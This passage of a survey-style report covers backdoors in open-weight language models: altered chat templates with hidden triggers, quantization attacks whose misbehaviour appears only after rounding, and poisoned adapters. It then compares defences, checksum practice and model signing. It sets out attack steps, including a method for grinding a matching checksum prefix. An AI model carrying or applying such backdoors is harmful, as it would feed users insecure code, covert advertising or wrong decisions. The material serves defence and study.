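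Existing defenses had little effect because they look for malicious instructions in emails, web pages and other material the agent reads, whereas the template's instruction arrives as part of the system prompt. In another set of tasks, one defense cut Mistral's rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task.

### BadTemplate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a simpler version in *BadTemplate*. Their template adds the same instruction to every conversation and relies on the model to detect the trigger. They asked models to classify texts, for example as spam or legitimate, and the hidden instruction specified which category to choose whenever a text contained the trigger. One trigger was the meaningless string "cf", and another was the sentence "I watched this movie".

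Tests of this attack covered six open models and five collections of texts. With the "cf" trigger, Llama 3.1 70B chose the attacker's category for all the text messages but only 36% of the product reviews. Mistral Small did so for 17% of the reviews, the rate expected by chance with six categories.

A permanent instruction can also make a model less accurate in ordinary use. Mistral Small's accuracy on text messages without the trigger fell from 77% to 52%, which a careful user might notice. Fogel and colleagues' templates avoid this problem by adding nothing until the trigger appears.

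Wang and colleagues also tested three commercial models, including GPT-4o mini. They couldn't change those models' templates, so they put the instruction in the system prompt, where it worked at least 91% of the time. This suggests that more capable models follow such instructions more reliably, but the test didn't involve altered files.

Hugging Face's checks missed the altered templates, as they had missed those of Fogel and colleagues. Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whether each of 40 altered templates contained harmful instructions. They asked five times per template, and GPT-4o never flagged 35 of the 40. A newer model might do better. The question was also hard, because an instruction to label a sentence "positive" doesn't look harmful out of context.

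### How rounding can hide a behavior

*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) examines a different attacker, who publishes a full-precision model and lets honest volunteers make the GGUF files.

The attack is possible because many weights round to the same stored code. In the earlier example with four weights, 0.27 became code 13, as would any weight between 0.225 and 0.275. An attacker could change 0.27 to 0.23 in the full-precision model without changing the quantized model, as long as the scale stayed the same.

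One such change has little effect, but a model has billions of weights, and changing many of them together can greatly alter how the full-precision version behaves. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that two full-precision models can behave differently even if they become identical when quantized.

The attack uses this freedom as follows:

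1. The attacker trains a model to misbehave.
2. The attacker quantizes it and estimates how far each weight could move without changing its code.
3. The attacker trains the full-precision model to behave well again, but keeps every weight within its range.
4. The attacker publishes the full-precision model. When a volunteer quantizes it, the rounding undoes the retraining and brings back the misbehavior.

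Earlier attacks worked on simple quantization methods, for which an attacker can calculate the exact range in which each weight can move without changing its quantized code. The k-quant family in GGUF is harder to attack because moving one weight can change the scale of its block, which can change the codes of neighboring weights. Egashira and colleagues used narrower, approximate ranges and did not change the weights that most affect the scales. Some codes still changed, but too few to make the attack fail.

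### The results in GGUF

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights, in nine GGUF formats that use 2 to 6 bits per weight. They trained the models to write insecure code, mention McDonald's or refuse harmless requests. The table shows the results for Llama when the same full-precision model had to produce a working attack in all nine formats.

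| Measure | Original model | Attacker's model, full precision | Attacker's model, Q4_K_M | Largest gap in any format |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Code samples with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 100.0% | 36.1% | 88.7 points |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 77.1% | 85.0 points |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.6% | 23.4% | 30.1 points |

The figures in the last column come from the paper's summary and are the largest gaps, not averages. In the common Q4_K_M format, the gaps were about 64, 76 and 22 points.

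The figure for insecure code overstates the decline from the original Llama, because the attacker's full-precision model wrote safer code than the original did. The decline is still severe, since in the worst format only 11.3% of the model's code samples were free of detected vulnerabilities, about 60 percentage points below the original. The good full-precision score could also attract people who care about security.

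A general benchmark would not have exposed the attack. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the original model scored 65.9%, while the model trained to write insecure code scored 65.6% at full precision and 64.8% when quantized to Q4_K_M.

Egashira and colleagues also removed safety training this way. Four small chat models complied with at most 15% of harmful requests at full precision, but with 75% to 94% when quantized to Q4_K_M.

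### Later attacks

The same method worked less well outside GGUF. With GPTQ, another popular quantization method, it still produced insecure code, but the McDonald's version almost never worked. *Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, addresses this by using outliers, which are weights far larger than their neighbors.

In the four-weight example, adding a weight of −8 to the block would raise the scale from 0.05 to 1, and the other four weights would all round to zero. An attacker can plant such outliers to choose which parts of the model get erased during quantization. The attack works on GPTQ, AWQ (a similar method) and GGUF's i-quants, a newer family than the k-quants.

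*Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger version of the original attack, aimed at people who download a full-precision model and quantize it themselves. In later tests reported in *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026), this version made Gemma 2 2B refuse every harmless request after quantization, while an older attack made it refuse 11%.

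Dardini and colleagues applied the idea to translation from English to Ukrainian. At 16-bit precision, their models never swapped friend and enemy in military messages, but after quantization they did so in up to 85% of cases. The messages were synthetic and probably more uniform than real ones, which may have made the swap easier to train. The attack didn't always work when the user chose a quantization method the attacker hadn't prepared for. *AGENTQ* (2026) extends quantization attacks to agents.

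An attacker may need to publish only an adapter, a small file of adjustments that a user adds to an existing model. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter with hidden behavior triggered by the rounding errors that quantization introduces into the official weights. The adapter passed tests with the full-precision model, but with a quantized one it made wrong decisions about a chosen kind of input. For instance, a content filter could label requests about illegal drugs as safe. The attacker didn't need to know which quantization method the user would choose.

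### Defenses for quantized models

One defense is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them. The noise pushes some weights across a rounding boundary, so the quantized model differs from the one the attacker trained. Egashira and colleagues found that this restored the original level of code security, but the right amount of noise depended on the model. Qwen2.5 3B needed a standard deviation of 0.001. For Llama 3.1 8B, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 began to reduce general performance. A volunteer who doesn't know what the attack does would have trouble choosing the amount. Noise also makes a conversion harder for others to reproduce unless the volunteer publishes the random seed.

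Seo and colleagues compared several newer defenses. Their own method, ReQOR, runs the full-precision and quantized versions on 50 harmless prompts and measures how quantization changes the output of each part of the model. It then adds a correction for the largest differences. On the older attacks, noise of 0.001 did about as well as ReQOR in most cases. The outlier attack was much harder to stop:

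| Defense | Success rate of the outlier attack |
|---|---:|
| None | 68.2% |
| Random noise | 58.7% |
| QVec | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard | 69.4% |
| ReQOR, small correction | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, full correction | 0.3% |

QVec, from *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026), is meant to cancel the overall shift that quantization causes in the weights. It stopped most of the older attacks but lowered MMLU scores by 5 to 11 points. QuantGuard adjusts how individual weights round, which may not help when an outlier has already distorted the scale.

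The full ReQOR correction raised the average size of the tested models from 2.8 to 4.9 GiB, which loses much of the benefit of quantization. The small correction added only about 0.1 GiB. Seo and colleagues tested 8-bit and 4-bit formats but not GGUF, and they did not test models that an attacker had designed to evade ReQOR. The method also needs the full-precision weights, so a person who has only a volunteer's GGUF file can't apply it and would have to rely on the volunteer to do so.

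A more basic precaution is to test the version that people will use. Li and colleagues propose running the same tests before and after quantization and looking for new errors. In *LLMQuA*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly call for integrity checks that account for how people deploy quantized models. But a comparison detects only errors in the behaviors it tests, so a knowledge quiz would miss a model that writes insecure code.

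### Who could do this, and what a checksum would show

The experiments require different people to be dishonest, which affects what an official checksum can reveal.

| Study | Who must be dishonest | Checksum of the official weights | What a user might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogel and colleagues, altered template | Anyone who re-uploads the model | Still matches if the weights are in a separate file | Nothing until the trigger appears, and then believable answers |
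| Wang and colleagues, altered template | Anyone who re-uploads the model | Still matches if the weights are in a separate file | Sometimes lower accuracy on ordinary texts |
| Egashira and colleagues, altered weights | The publisher of the full-precision model | Matches the attacker's release, but not the original Llama or Qwen | Nothing at full precision, and odd behavior after quantization |
| Li and colleagues, adapter | The publisher of the adapter | Still matches | Wrong decisions on one kind of input after quantization |

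A GGUF file's checksum covers the whole file, including the template, so changing the template changes the checksum, but the developer often publishes no GGUF version to compare it with. If an attacker copied a well-known volunteer's file and altered the template, comparing the copy's checksum with the volunteer's would reveal the change. This comparison would not help if the attacker had also converted the model to GGUF.

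The quantization attacks are less of a threat to users who want an ordinary copy of an official model. Honestly converting Meta's own Llama weights can't introduce this backdoor. A dishonest converter has simpler options, such as quantizing a different model, but rebuilding the file from the official weights could reveal that. The attacks matter more for modified models, such as uncensored editions, because their uploaders publish new full-precision weights. Even an exact rebuild of the GGUF file from those weights would reproduce any backdoor in them.

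Users would quickly notice a model that mentions McDonald's in three quarters of its answers. They would also notice frequent refusals, but might blame them on the model's safety training or the loss of quality from quantization. Insecure code is the most worrying of the three behaviors because it usually works and few people check it. A real attacker would probably also choose a rarer behavior, since only researchers need it to be frequent enough to measure.

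### Compared with a bundled installer

The toolbar that came with Nmap was a separate program. A user could see it in the browser, antivirus software could flag it, and removing it left Nmap intact. Mir2k's trojan was also separate, stored as a distinct block of data after the weights.

An altered template is harder to see. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines, using only ordinary template commands, to templates that can run to hundreds of lines. But a template is still text, and anyone who finds the change can restore the original and keep the model. Fogel and colleagues also wrote protective templates that, together with a safety-oriented system prompt, made models refuse more malicious requests.

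A backdoor in altered weights is spread across a huge number of small changes, each within the normal range of rounding, so the user has no separate component to find or remove. The user can delete the model or try a repair such as ReQOR.

The installers were worse in one way, because a toolbar or trojan acts on the computer by itself once it is running. An altered template or set of weights can only change what the model writes, so it does harm only if someone trusts the answer, runs the code or gives an agent permission to act.

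The McDonald's and link experiments resemble the old business of paid offers, since in both a product people wanted also delivers something for a third party. The template version would take far less work to produce. Fogel and colleagues say their tool lets a researcher make an altered file in under a minute, whereas the weight attacks require training a model twice. This fits the prediction that tampering usually adds something around a working product, and both Mir2k and timdedid used templates.

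None of these experiments can show how often anyone tampers with models this way, because the researchers chose the models and triggers and knew what misbehavior to measure. Most of the weight experiments used small models from 2024, so the success rates may not carry over to current models. To count the weight attacks on a hub, someone would have to quantize every full-precision model there and test both versions without knowing which behavior to look for.

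## Checksums and whether people use them

A checksum reveals tampering only if the user compares it with a correct one, and for volunteers' conversions a correct one is often unavailable. Studies of ordinary software also show that few people compare checksums, and that many who do compare them carelessly.

### What a match proves

The SHA-256 value of the word "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and the value of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 value as an existing one, so a user can treat files with matching values as identical.

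To check a download, the user gets a reference value from the file's maker, computes the value of the file on their own disk (with `shasum` on a Mac, for example, or `certutil` on Windows) and compares all 64 digits. The computation is reliable, so the check depends mostly on where the reference value came from. *Caleta* (Fisa, 2026), which describes a program that checks local models before running them, points out that a checksum ties a file to an expected value but does not identify who supplied it. An attacker who can replace both the file and the reference value can make them match, so the user should get the value by a separate route, such as from the developer's own website when the file is on someone else's server.

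### Three downloads

Suppose a user downloads what a stranger on Hugging Face says is an unchanged mirror of Qwen's official weights. Hugging Face shows a SHA-256 value for every large file, so the user can compare the stranger's files with the ones on Qwen's own page. If all the values match, the weights are Qwen's. Any mismatch means the copy is not a mirror of the current release, though the cause could be tampering, a damaged upload or a file that Qwen has since replaced. The user can't tell which from the checksum, but can download from Qwen instead. They should also compare the small text files, because a stranger could rewrite the chat template without changing the weights.

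Suppose the user wants a 4-bit version made by a volunteer. Even if the volunteer is honest, the file's checksum can't match the one for Qwen's full-precision file. It usually won't match the checksum of another volunteer's honest 4-bit conversion either. A mismatch therefore doesn't show whether the file was tampered with. Someone would first have to create a reference checksum by rebuilding the file from the official weights.

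The problem disappears when the developer publishes the small version too, since any copy of it is then a mirror. A conversion with a published checksum is also easy to identify later. Fisa tested Caleta with a 4-bit Qwen2.5 model of 491,400,032 bytes, whose publisher had declared a SHA-256 value. Anyone repeating the test can confirm they have the same file, though they still have to decide whether to trust its publisher.

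In the third case, an uploader adds a trojan to a model, computes the checksum of the finished file and posts that checksum on the model's page. Everyone who downloads the file intact and checks it gets a match. The check is useful for detecting errors after a long download over a bad connection, but it can't detect the trojan, which was already in the file when the checksum was computed. Checking might even leave users worse off, because the match could reassure them.

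Once somebody else has examined a bad file, its checksum can be used to identify other copies. When Cornelißen found the malicious copy on Ollama's site, the warning sign was that its checksum matched that of a known bad file.

### Linux Mint's hacked website

Getting the reference value from the maker's website is normally good advice, but it fails if an attacker controls the website. This happened to Linux Mint, a popular free operating system, on 20 February 2016. The project announced that intruders had made a copy of the system with a backdoor and linked to that copy from the official download page. They got in through WordPress, the software behind the project's blog. The only edition known to be affected was 17.3 Cinnamon, and people who used torrents or direct links got the genuine file.

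According to gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised*, the attacker also changed the checksum on the website so that the altered system would pass the check. *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* explains that anyone able to change a download link can also change the checksum beside it. A better checksum function doesn't prevent this, and neither does HTTPS, as the project's leader, Clement Lefebvre, told readers who blamed the site for not using it. The server would have sent the same false information over an encrypted connection.

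Checksums still helped to expose the attack, because the project had published them in many places. The attacker could change the website but not every mirror and old announcement. Lefebvre wrote that the team heard about the problem quickly because people had found contradictory values. One user in New Zealand downloaded two copies through links labelled for different mirrors. Both links led to the attacker's file, so the copies had the same wrong checksum, and comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The user had a correct value from elsewhere and didn't install either copy.

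One less careful person had spent a couple of hours trying to install the altered system before reading the announcement, and admitted to not having checked it. CNCF TAG Security's *Hacked Linux Mint* puts the number of people who downloaded it in the hundreds. *Hacker Explains How He Put “Backdoor” in Hundreds of Linux Mint Downloads* reports that the attacker claimed control of a "few hundred" installations out of more than a thousand downloads that day, but the attacker had a reason to exaggerate.

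The announcement had the same weakness as the download page, because it listed the correct checksums on the blog of a project whose website was still under attack. A reader asked how anyone could know the checksums were genuine. Lefebvre directed the reader to a mirror in Ireland that also had signed checksums, which the intruders could not have forged without the developers' keys. Other readers warned that the download links still led to the altered system, and the team took the server offline.

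The checksums on the blog used MD5, an old type. The known attacks on MD5 let an attacker create two files with the same checksum, but matching a file that someone else has already published is far harder. *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* therefore overstates the danger when it warns that an attacker could easily have built a backdoored system with the same MD5 value as the real one. If model hubs relied on MD5 instead of SHA-256, which prevents these attacks, a dishonest volunteer could create both a clean conversion and a harmful one with the same checksum, let reviewers approve the clean one, and then switch to the harmful one.

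Many websites have Linux Mint's weakness. *Towards Usable Checksums* (Cherubini, Meylan and colleagues, 2018) examined the download pages of 20 popular programs in April 2018. Nine appeared to keep the checksum and the program on the same server, so a single break-in could have compromised both. Two sent the checksum without encryption by default. Five, including GIMP's, offered only MD5 or the similarly outdated SHA-1, and only six gave instructions or explained what a checksum was for. The study included only programs that published something to check, so typical download pages were probably worse.

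Model hubs face the same risk. Hugging Face had a break-in in July 2026, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models.

### How many people check

Cherubini and colleagues also surveyed 2,000 internet users in the United States. About 71% of those who used a computer installed programs from places where someone could have altered them, such as developers' websites and file-sharing networks. Only 1.7% said they verified their downloads.

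Survey respondents saw a checksum and were asked what they would do if they found one on a download page. The right answer, checking that the file was intact, was chosen by 5.2%. Another 18.2% said the checksum would make them doubt the website and look for something else. By these figures, a developer who publishes a checksum without explaining it may put off more than three people for each one who understands it. Real behavior could differ, because people often describe their security habits inaccurately.

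*A Study on the Use of Checksums for Integrity Verification* (Meylan, Cherubini and colleagues, 2020) also reports a field test that followed the survey. For four months, 134 students in Switzerland used a browser extension that recorded their downloads and looked for checksums on the pages they visited. When a page had a checksum, the extension sometimes asked the student whether they had noticed it. Of 35 valid answers, 28 were "no" and three were "not sure". Only one student explained roughly correctly what the checksum was for.

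After some downloads, the extension also asked what the student would do with the file before opening it. In 124 of 155 answers, the student planned to open it directly. Four answers mentioned a virus scan. One mentioned a checksum, and that student would compute it only if they didn't trust the publisher.

The extension found a usable checksum for only 17 of the roughly 2,000 programs and archives the students downloaded, or just under 1%, and all 17 downloads matched their checksums. This share may be slightly too low, because the extension overlooked checksums kept in separate files. The paper's summary gives a figure of 0.01% for the websites linking to executable files that provided checksums. That figure is misleading because it divides 70 page visits by all 657,608 in the study, and most of those pages presumably had no program to download.

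People who run models on their own computers probably know more about checksums than the average American or Swiss student, but neither study included them as a group. The same researchers' laboratory experiment also suggests that knowledge alone doesn't make people careful.

### Looking at the first few digits

For the laboratory experiment, the researchers recruited 40 students and tracked their eye movements while they downloaded four programs. The instructions gave the exact command for computing each SHA-256 value and told the students to compare it with the one on the web page. For the third program, a file-sharing tool called Transmission, the two values had the same first ten and last ten digits, but the 44 in between were different.

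Fifteen of the 40 students (38%) missed the mismatch. They had been told to look for it and had no distractions, so the error rate at home is likely higher. The 12 students who already knew about checksums did no better than the others, though the group was too small to rule out a modest difference. Meylan and colleagues suggest that people who understand checksums may take shortcuts because they know that an accidental change to a file would almost certainly alter the checksum's first digits.

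The eye tracker showed how students missed the mismatch. They looked at the first quarter of the checksum more than twice as often as the last quarter. Even on the three programs with correct checksums, students who later caught the mismatch looked at the checksum for an average of 15.6 seconds, compared with 4.0 seconds for those who missed it. Careful students typically looked back and forth between the two windows about ten times, and one did so 26 times.

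Checking the first few digits of a checksum is enough to catch a damaged download, but not a file that an attacker has prepared to match those digits. Each digit has 16 possible values, so a file matches the first eight digits by chance once in 16⁸ tries on average, or about once in 4.3 billion.

The search is easy with a model file because programs that load GGUF files ignore anything after the last tensor. An attacker can put a counter there, increase it by one and compute the checksum again until the first eight digits match. SHA-256 processes a file in order, in 64-byte blocks, so the attacker's program can save its progress just before the counter and recompute only the end. Each try then takes no longer for a 40 GB model than for a tiny one. The table is based on ten million tries per second, a modest rate for this kind of work.

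| Digits the user compares | Average tries needed | Time at ten million tries per second |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 4.3 billion | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 1.1 trillion | 31 hours |
| 16 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 58,000 years |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 billion years |
| 64 | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | Impossible in practice |

A rich attacker could use many faster machines. Meylan and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that matching 20 digits, as in their experiment, would cost between $610,000 and $16 billion. They think matching only the first ten would probably fool about as many people, since few look closely at the last digits. Anyone with a decent computer could match ten digits, given some time.

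The simplest solution is to let a program compare the checksums. A user can paste the reference checksum into a search box or a one-line script, which checks every digit, including any the user would have skipped.

### Warnings that people ignore

Automatic checking saves people from comparing checksums themselves, but they may ignore the result. In the second half of the laboratory experiment, the students used an early version of the browser extension, which compared the checksums for them. When it warned that a copy of the audio editor Audacity didn't match, only 40% stopped. The most common explanation from those who continued was that they ignore pop-ups on web pages because there are so many and some are scams.

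The researchers made the extension stricter for the field test. It deleted any file that failed the check, and a user who still wanted the file had to click "Download again (dangerous)". At the end of the four months, the students had to install two programs, one of which had a false checksum on its page. Of the 48 students whose extension showed warnings, 12 (25%) refused to install that program. Among the 69 who got no warnings, everyone who understood the instructions installed it.

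The warning clearly had an effect, but the 25% is a poor guide to what people would do with a real download. The university had told the students to install the program, and they had to complete the task to be paid. Most of those who overrode the warning said they trusted the university. That was a sensible reason in an experiment, but people might also override a warning about a well-known volunteer's model because they trust the volunteer.

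A program that stops when a checksum doesn't match doesn't rely on the user to decide whether to continue. Package managers, which install software on Linux and other systems, already check each download against a listed checksum automatically.

### What model tools check automatically

Ollama works much like a package manager. When a user requests a model, Ollama first downloads a manifest that identifies each piece by its SHA-256 value. It then downloads the pieces, computes their values and rejects any that don't match, so the user doesn't have to compare 64-digit values by eye. This design is called content addressing, because a piece's name comes from its contents.

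But the manifest comes from the same place as the model and describes whatever the uploader published, so checking against it is an automated version of the third download above. If an uploader replaces the template, the new manifest lists the new template's checksum, and Ollama accepts it. The name a user types, such as a model and its size, can also refer to a different manifest later.

On Hugging Face, a user can avoid such surprises by pinning a revision. The hub keeps a history of each repository and identifies every version by a commit hash. Download tools normally fetch the latest version, but a user who requests a specific commit gets the same files each time. Requesting a branch by name, such as "main", doesn't guarantee the same files because the branch changes whenever the owner uploads something.

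Pinning would have only partly protected users from Mir2k's uncensored models. A server pinned to the 24 November version would have kept the clean template, but also the trojan. Someone who first pinned the model on 27 November would have kept the malicious template.

Pinning is more valuable when an attacker takes over the account of a trusted volunteer. Users who had already pinned the honest version would keep it, while new users and anyone who updated would get the altered one. But pinned users also miss genuine corrections, such as a developer's repair to a faulty template, until they update.

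Caleta combines these checks for people who run GGUF files with llama.cpp. The user records the model's source, exact size and expected SHA-256 value, and Caleta won't start the model if the size or checksum is wrong. It can check the llama.cpp program in the same way, which would help against a fake or altered copy. Fisa acknowledges that someone with access to the computer could still swap the model between the check and loading.

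| Check | Damaged download | Later change by the uploader or a hijacker | Dishonest uploader |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 value on Hugging Face | Detected if the user compares it | Detected if the user kept the old value | Detected only for a mirror, by comparing it with the official page |
| Ollama's automatic check | Detected | Accepted at the next download | Not detected |
| Pinned revision on Hugging Face | Needs a separate check | Avoided while the pin stays in place | Not detected |
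| Caleta | Detected | Detected | Detected only if the expected value comes from the model's maker |

Both exceptions in the last column require a value from the model's maker, and the only maker of an uncensored edition like Mir2k's is the uploader.

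## Signed model releases and how many there are

A checksum is only as reliable as the place where the user found it. A digital signature reduces this problem because a user who knows which key or login a developer signs with can check copies of that developer's releases from any source, including a stranger's account. Nvidia and IBM sign models they publish. There is little public evidence about whether most other developers do, and the software that runs models generally leaves signature checks to the user.

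### From checksums to a signature

The main method is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Staff at Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer, the company that exposed the fake Privacy Filter, led the work. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the first stable version of the software in April 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, which works like this:

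1. The developer's signing program computes a checksum, such as SHA-256, for every file in the release.
2. It lists the file names and checksums in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, which ties the whole list to one key or login.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature in a small separate file, usually called model.sig. The developer publishes this file beside the model, whose own files stay the same.
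5. The user's program checks the signature against the identity the user expects. It then computes the checksum of each downloaded file and compares it with the manifest.

If one file differs, the whole check fails. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 2B model, which passed right after signing but failed once its configuration file was deleted.

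A signed manifest is safer than a separate signature for each file because it specifies which files belong together. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine the weights from a developer's newest release with a faulty chat template from an older one, and every file would still have a valid signature.

Manifests also suit large models. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, points out that a program can compute the checksums of many files at once. If a repository offers the same model in several formats, a user can check just the files they need.

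### Signing with a key or a login

Traditionally, a developer signs a release with a private key and publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. A thief who copies the private key can sign as the developer. Google argues that the average developer doesn't want to look after such keys or replace them after a theft.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets developers sign with a login instead. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process for models:

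1. The developer, or the system that trains the model, proves its identity through a login provider.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity. It lasts only long enough to sign one model.
3. The program signs the manifest, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record that only grows.
4. The program adds proof of the log entry to model.sig.

People can still check the signature after the certificate expires, because the log entry shows that the developer signed while the certificate was valid. The log also lets the company discover whether an employee or a thief has used its login to sign a bad model.

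A rogue insider can still release a new model signed as the company, and the log helps only if somebody is watching it. Sigstore's claim that such an insider "cannot release new models as if they are signed by the company" is therefore too strong. Google's similar statement that the log guarantees every user the same model is also imprecise, because a developer could sign a special version for one victim. Doing so would leave a public record that the developer had signed two versions.

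Users still have to find out whose signature to expect. Josefsson (2026) complained on a security mailing list that newer signing tools have "given up on solving" the distribution of public keys, a problem the older PGP system tried to address. Sigstore users don't need a developer's long-term key, but they need to know the developer's login. Josefsson was less worried about Sigstore's dependence on a central log, because outsiders can monitor the log.

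### Checking a Granite model

IBM's *granite-4.1-8b* page on Hugging Face lists 16 files totalling 17.6 GB, including four weight files, the chat template, the tokenizer, the configuration and an 11.1 kB signature file, model.sig. According to IBM's *Signature verification*, its signed Granite models should carry the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com, confirmed by IBM's login service.

The user downloads every file and gives the checking program the signature file, the email address and the login service. The program needs the login service because a less strict one might confirm the address for somebody who doesn't own it. The program confirms that the certificate names both the address and the service, checks the log entry and the signature, and then computes the files' checksums. If everything matches, it reports success.

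Suppose a stranger copies the release, adds a hidden instruction to the chat template and uploads it under a name that looks like IBM's. If the stranger leaves IBM's model.sig in place, the check fails because the template's checksum no longer matches. So the stranger signs the altered files with a new email account. The model page then shows a command for checking the signature, with the stranger's address filled in.

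A user who pastes that command will see that verification succeeded. The result is correct, since the owner of that address did sign those files and nobody has changed them since, but the address isn't IBM's. Red Hat's demonstration shows how easily someone other than IBM can sign IBM's model, since it uses an ordinary login and needs no permission from IBM.

| Files the user has | Identity the user enters | Result |
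|---|---|---|
| IBM's release, unchanged | IBM's | Succeeds |
| IBM's release with an altered template and the old signature | IBM's | Fails |
| Altered release that a stranger has signed | IBM's | Fails |
| Altered release that a stranger has signed | The stranger's, copied from the model page | Succeeds |
| An older IBM release under a newer name | IBM's | Succeeds |

The user can avoid the mistake in the fourth row by getting the identity from IBM's website. CoSAI recommends deciding whose signature to trust before checking whether it is valid, and a user who copies the identity from the model page skips that decision.

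The last row concerns a different problem. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, notes that anything the expected signer has ever signed will pass, so an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an old version with a known fault or another model from the same company. Kliukovkin proposes checking the signed model name and, where possible, the version. The proposal leaves open how to make sure a signed version is recent.

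An attacker can also delete the signature. A system that accepts unsigned models with a warning gives no protection against this, so Kliukovkin's design refuses to start a model if the signature is missing or the check crashes.

### Signatures that cover only some files

A developer might sign only a model's weights. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested what an attacker could do with the remaining files. They left the weights alone and changed the wrapper code, which prepares prompts and formats answers, and a settings file that the code reads. Together, the two changes altered what the user saw in harmless ways, such as by adding a banner or disclaimer.

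The researchers tried this with 15 models and reported their main comparison of defenses for five. Without a defense, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases. It still appeared in 75% to 82% when signatures covered the weights and software packages but not the wrapper and settings.

The drop shouldn't count as partial protection, because a signature can't block changes to files it doesn't cover, and the researchers attribute results below 100% to how each task formats, reads or filters the output. Scanning the settings or the wrapper code for suspicious content did about as well as partial signing, and the altered output appeared in 71% to 80% of cases.

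Signing the whole bundle prevents the attack, according to Arif and colleagues, because the altered wrapper and settings would no longer match the signed manifest. This follows from how signatures work, so it applies to any model. But it works only if the original developer signed the bundle and the user checks that the signature is that developer's, because an attacker who publishes a new bundle can sign all of it.

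IBM, for example, signs the whole bundle for its Granite release. Its command leaves out only Git's own files, so the check covers the template and configuration as well as the weights. IBM also tells users to check that nobody has added files. This matters because the fake Privacy Filter relied on an extra script, which a check of the weights alone would have missed.

A signature that covers every file in a release has to be redone whenever any of them changes. On the Granite 4.1 page, the signature and the readme are both about a month newer than the weights. IBM probably edited the readme, which changed its checksum, and had to sign the release again. Signing again takes little work, but if a developer forgets, users' checks will fail even though nobody has tampered with the files.

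A signature on a GGUF file covers its chat template as well as the weights. It doesn't cover the separate files that can override the template for Ollama users, and it wouldn't have prevented the Gemma 4 error, which arose on the hub.

### Who signs in 2026

Nvidia has the largest known collection of signed models. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The catalogue marks signed models with a "Signed" badge. The practice has continued, and Nvidia (2026) lists two versions of its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model from August 2026 with the badge.

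Users can misread the badge as a signature from the model's original developer. Nvidia's own example is a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that Nvidia published those files, but Meta didn't sign them, so users have to trust Nvidia to have copied the model correctly.

Nvidia's instructions also have a weakness similar to Linux Mint's, because the user downloads the model, its signature and the certificate for checking the signature from the same catalogue service. An attacker who took over the service could replace all three, and the check would succeed. A user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

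IBM began signing its models with Granite 4.0. *IBM Granite 4.0*, by Soule and Bergmann, says that IBM signs all the Granite 4 checkpoints (the saved model versions it releases) and ships a model.sig file with each. The signatures work on Hugging Face without special support from the hub, which is useful evidence for other developers. IBM still calls the feature experimental and warns that changes to it may break existing checks.

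It is unclear how many of the other large open-weight developers sign their releases. Google employees helped create OMS, and the format's announcement lists contributors from Meta and Microsoft, but a company can support a standard without using it for its own releases. There seems to be no count of OMS signatures on Hugging Face. Someone could make a rough count fairly easily by searching repositories for files named model.sig, but would have to check each signature to learn whether it was valid and who made it.

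Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has tried signing models for its users. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), a prototype signed each model during upload under the uploader's Kaggle identity, and developers didn't have to change how they worked. The site then checked the signature and showed the result. *Case Study* calls this an experiment and gives no date for a full launch or number of signed models.

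### Older surveys of Hugging Face

The published counts cover an older kind of signature. Hugging Face stores each repository as a series of commits, or saved changes. Its *Signing commits with GPG* explains how users can sign commits with GPG, a key-based tool, so that the site marks them as verified. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%.

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared Hugging Face with three sites for ordinary software, measuring how common signing was and how many signatures were usable.

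| Site | What it distributes | Approach to signing | Usable signatures |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Docker Hub | Container images | Provides a dedicated tool | 100% |
| Maven Central | Java packages | Requires signatures | 68.5% |
| PyPI | Python packages | Had reduced its emphasis on signing | 50.2% |
| Hugging Face | AI models | Took no position | 20.2% |

The last column gives the share of existing signatures that were sound, not the share of packages with a signature. If the rate for Hugging Face also applied to the 132 repositories in the earlier survey, about 27 would have had a sound signature. This estimate is rough because the two surveys used different samples and a repository can have many signed commits.

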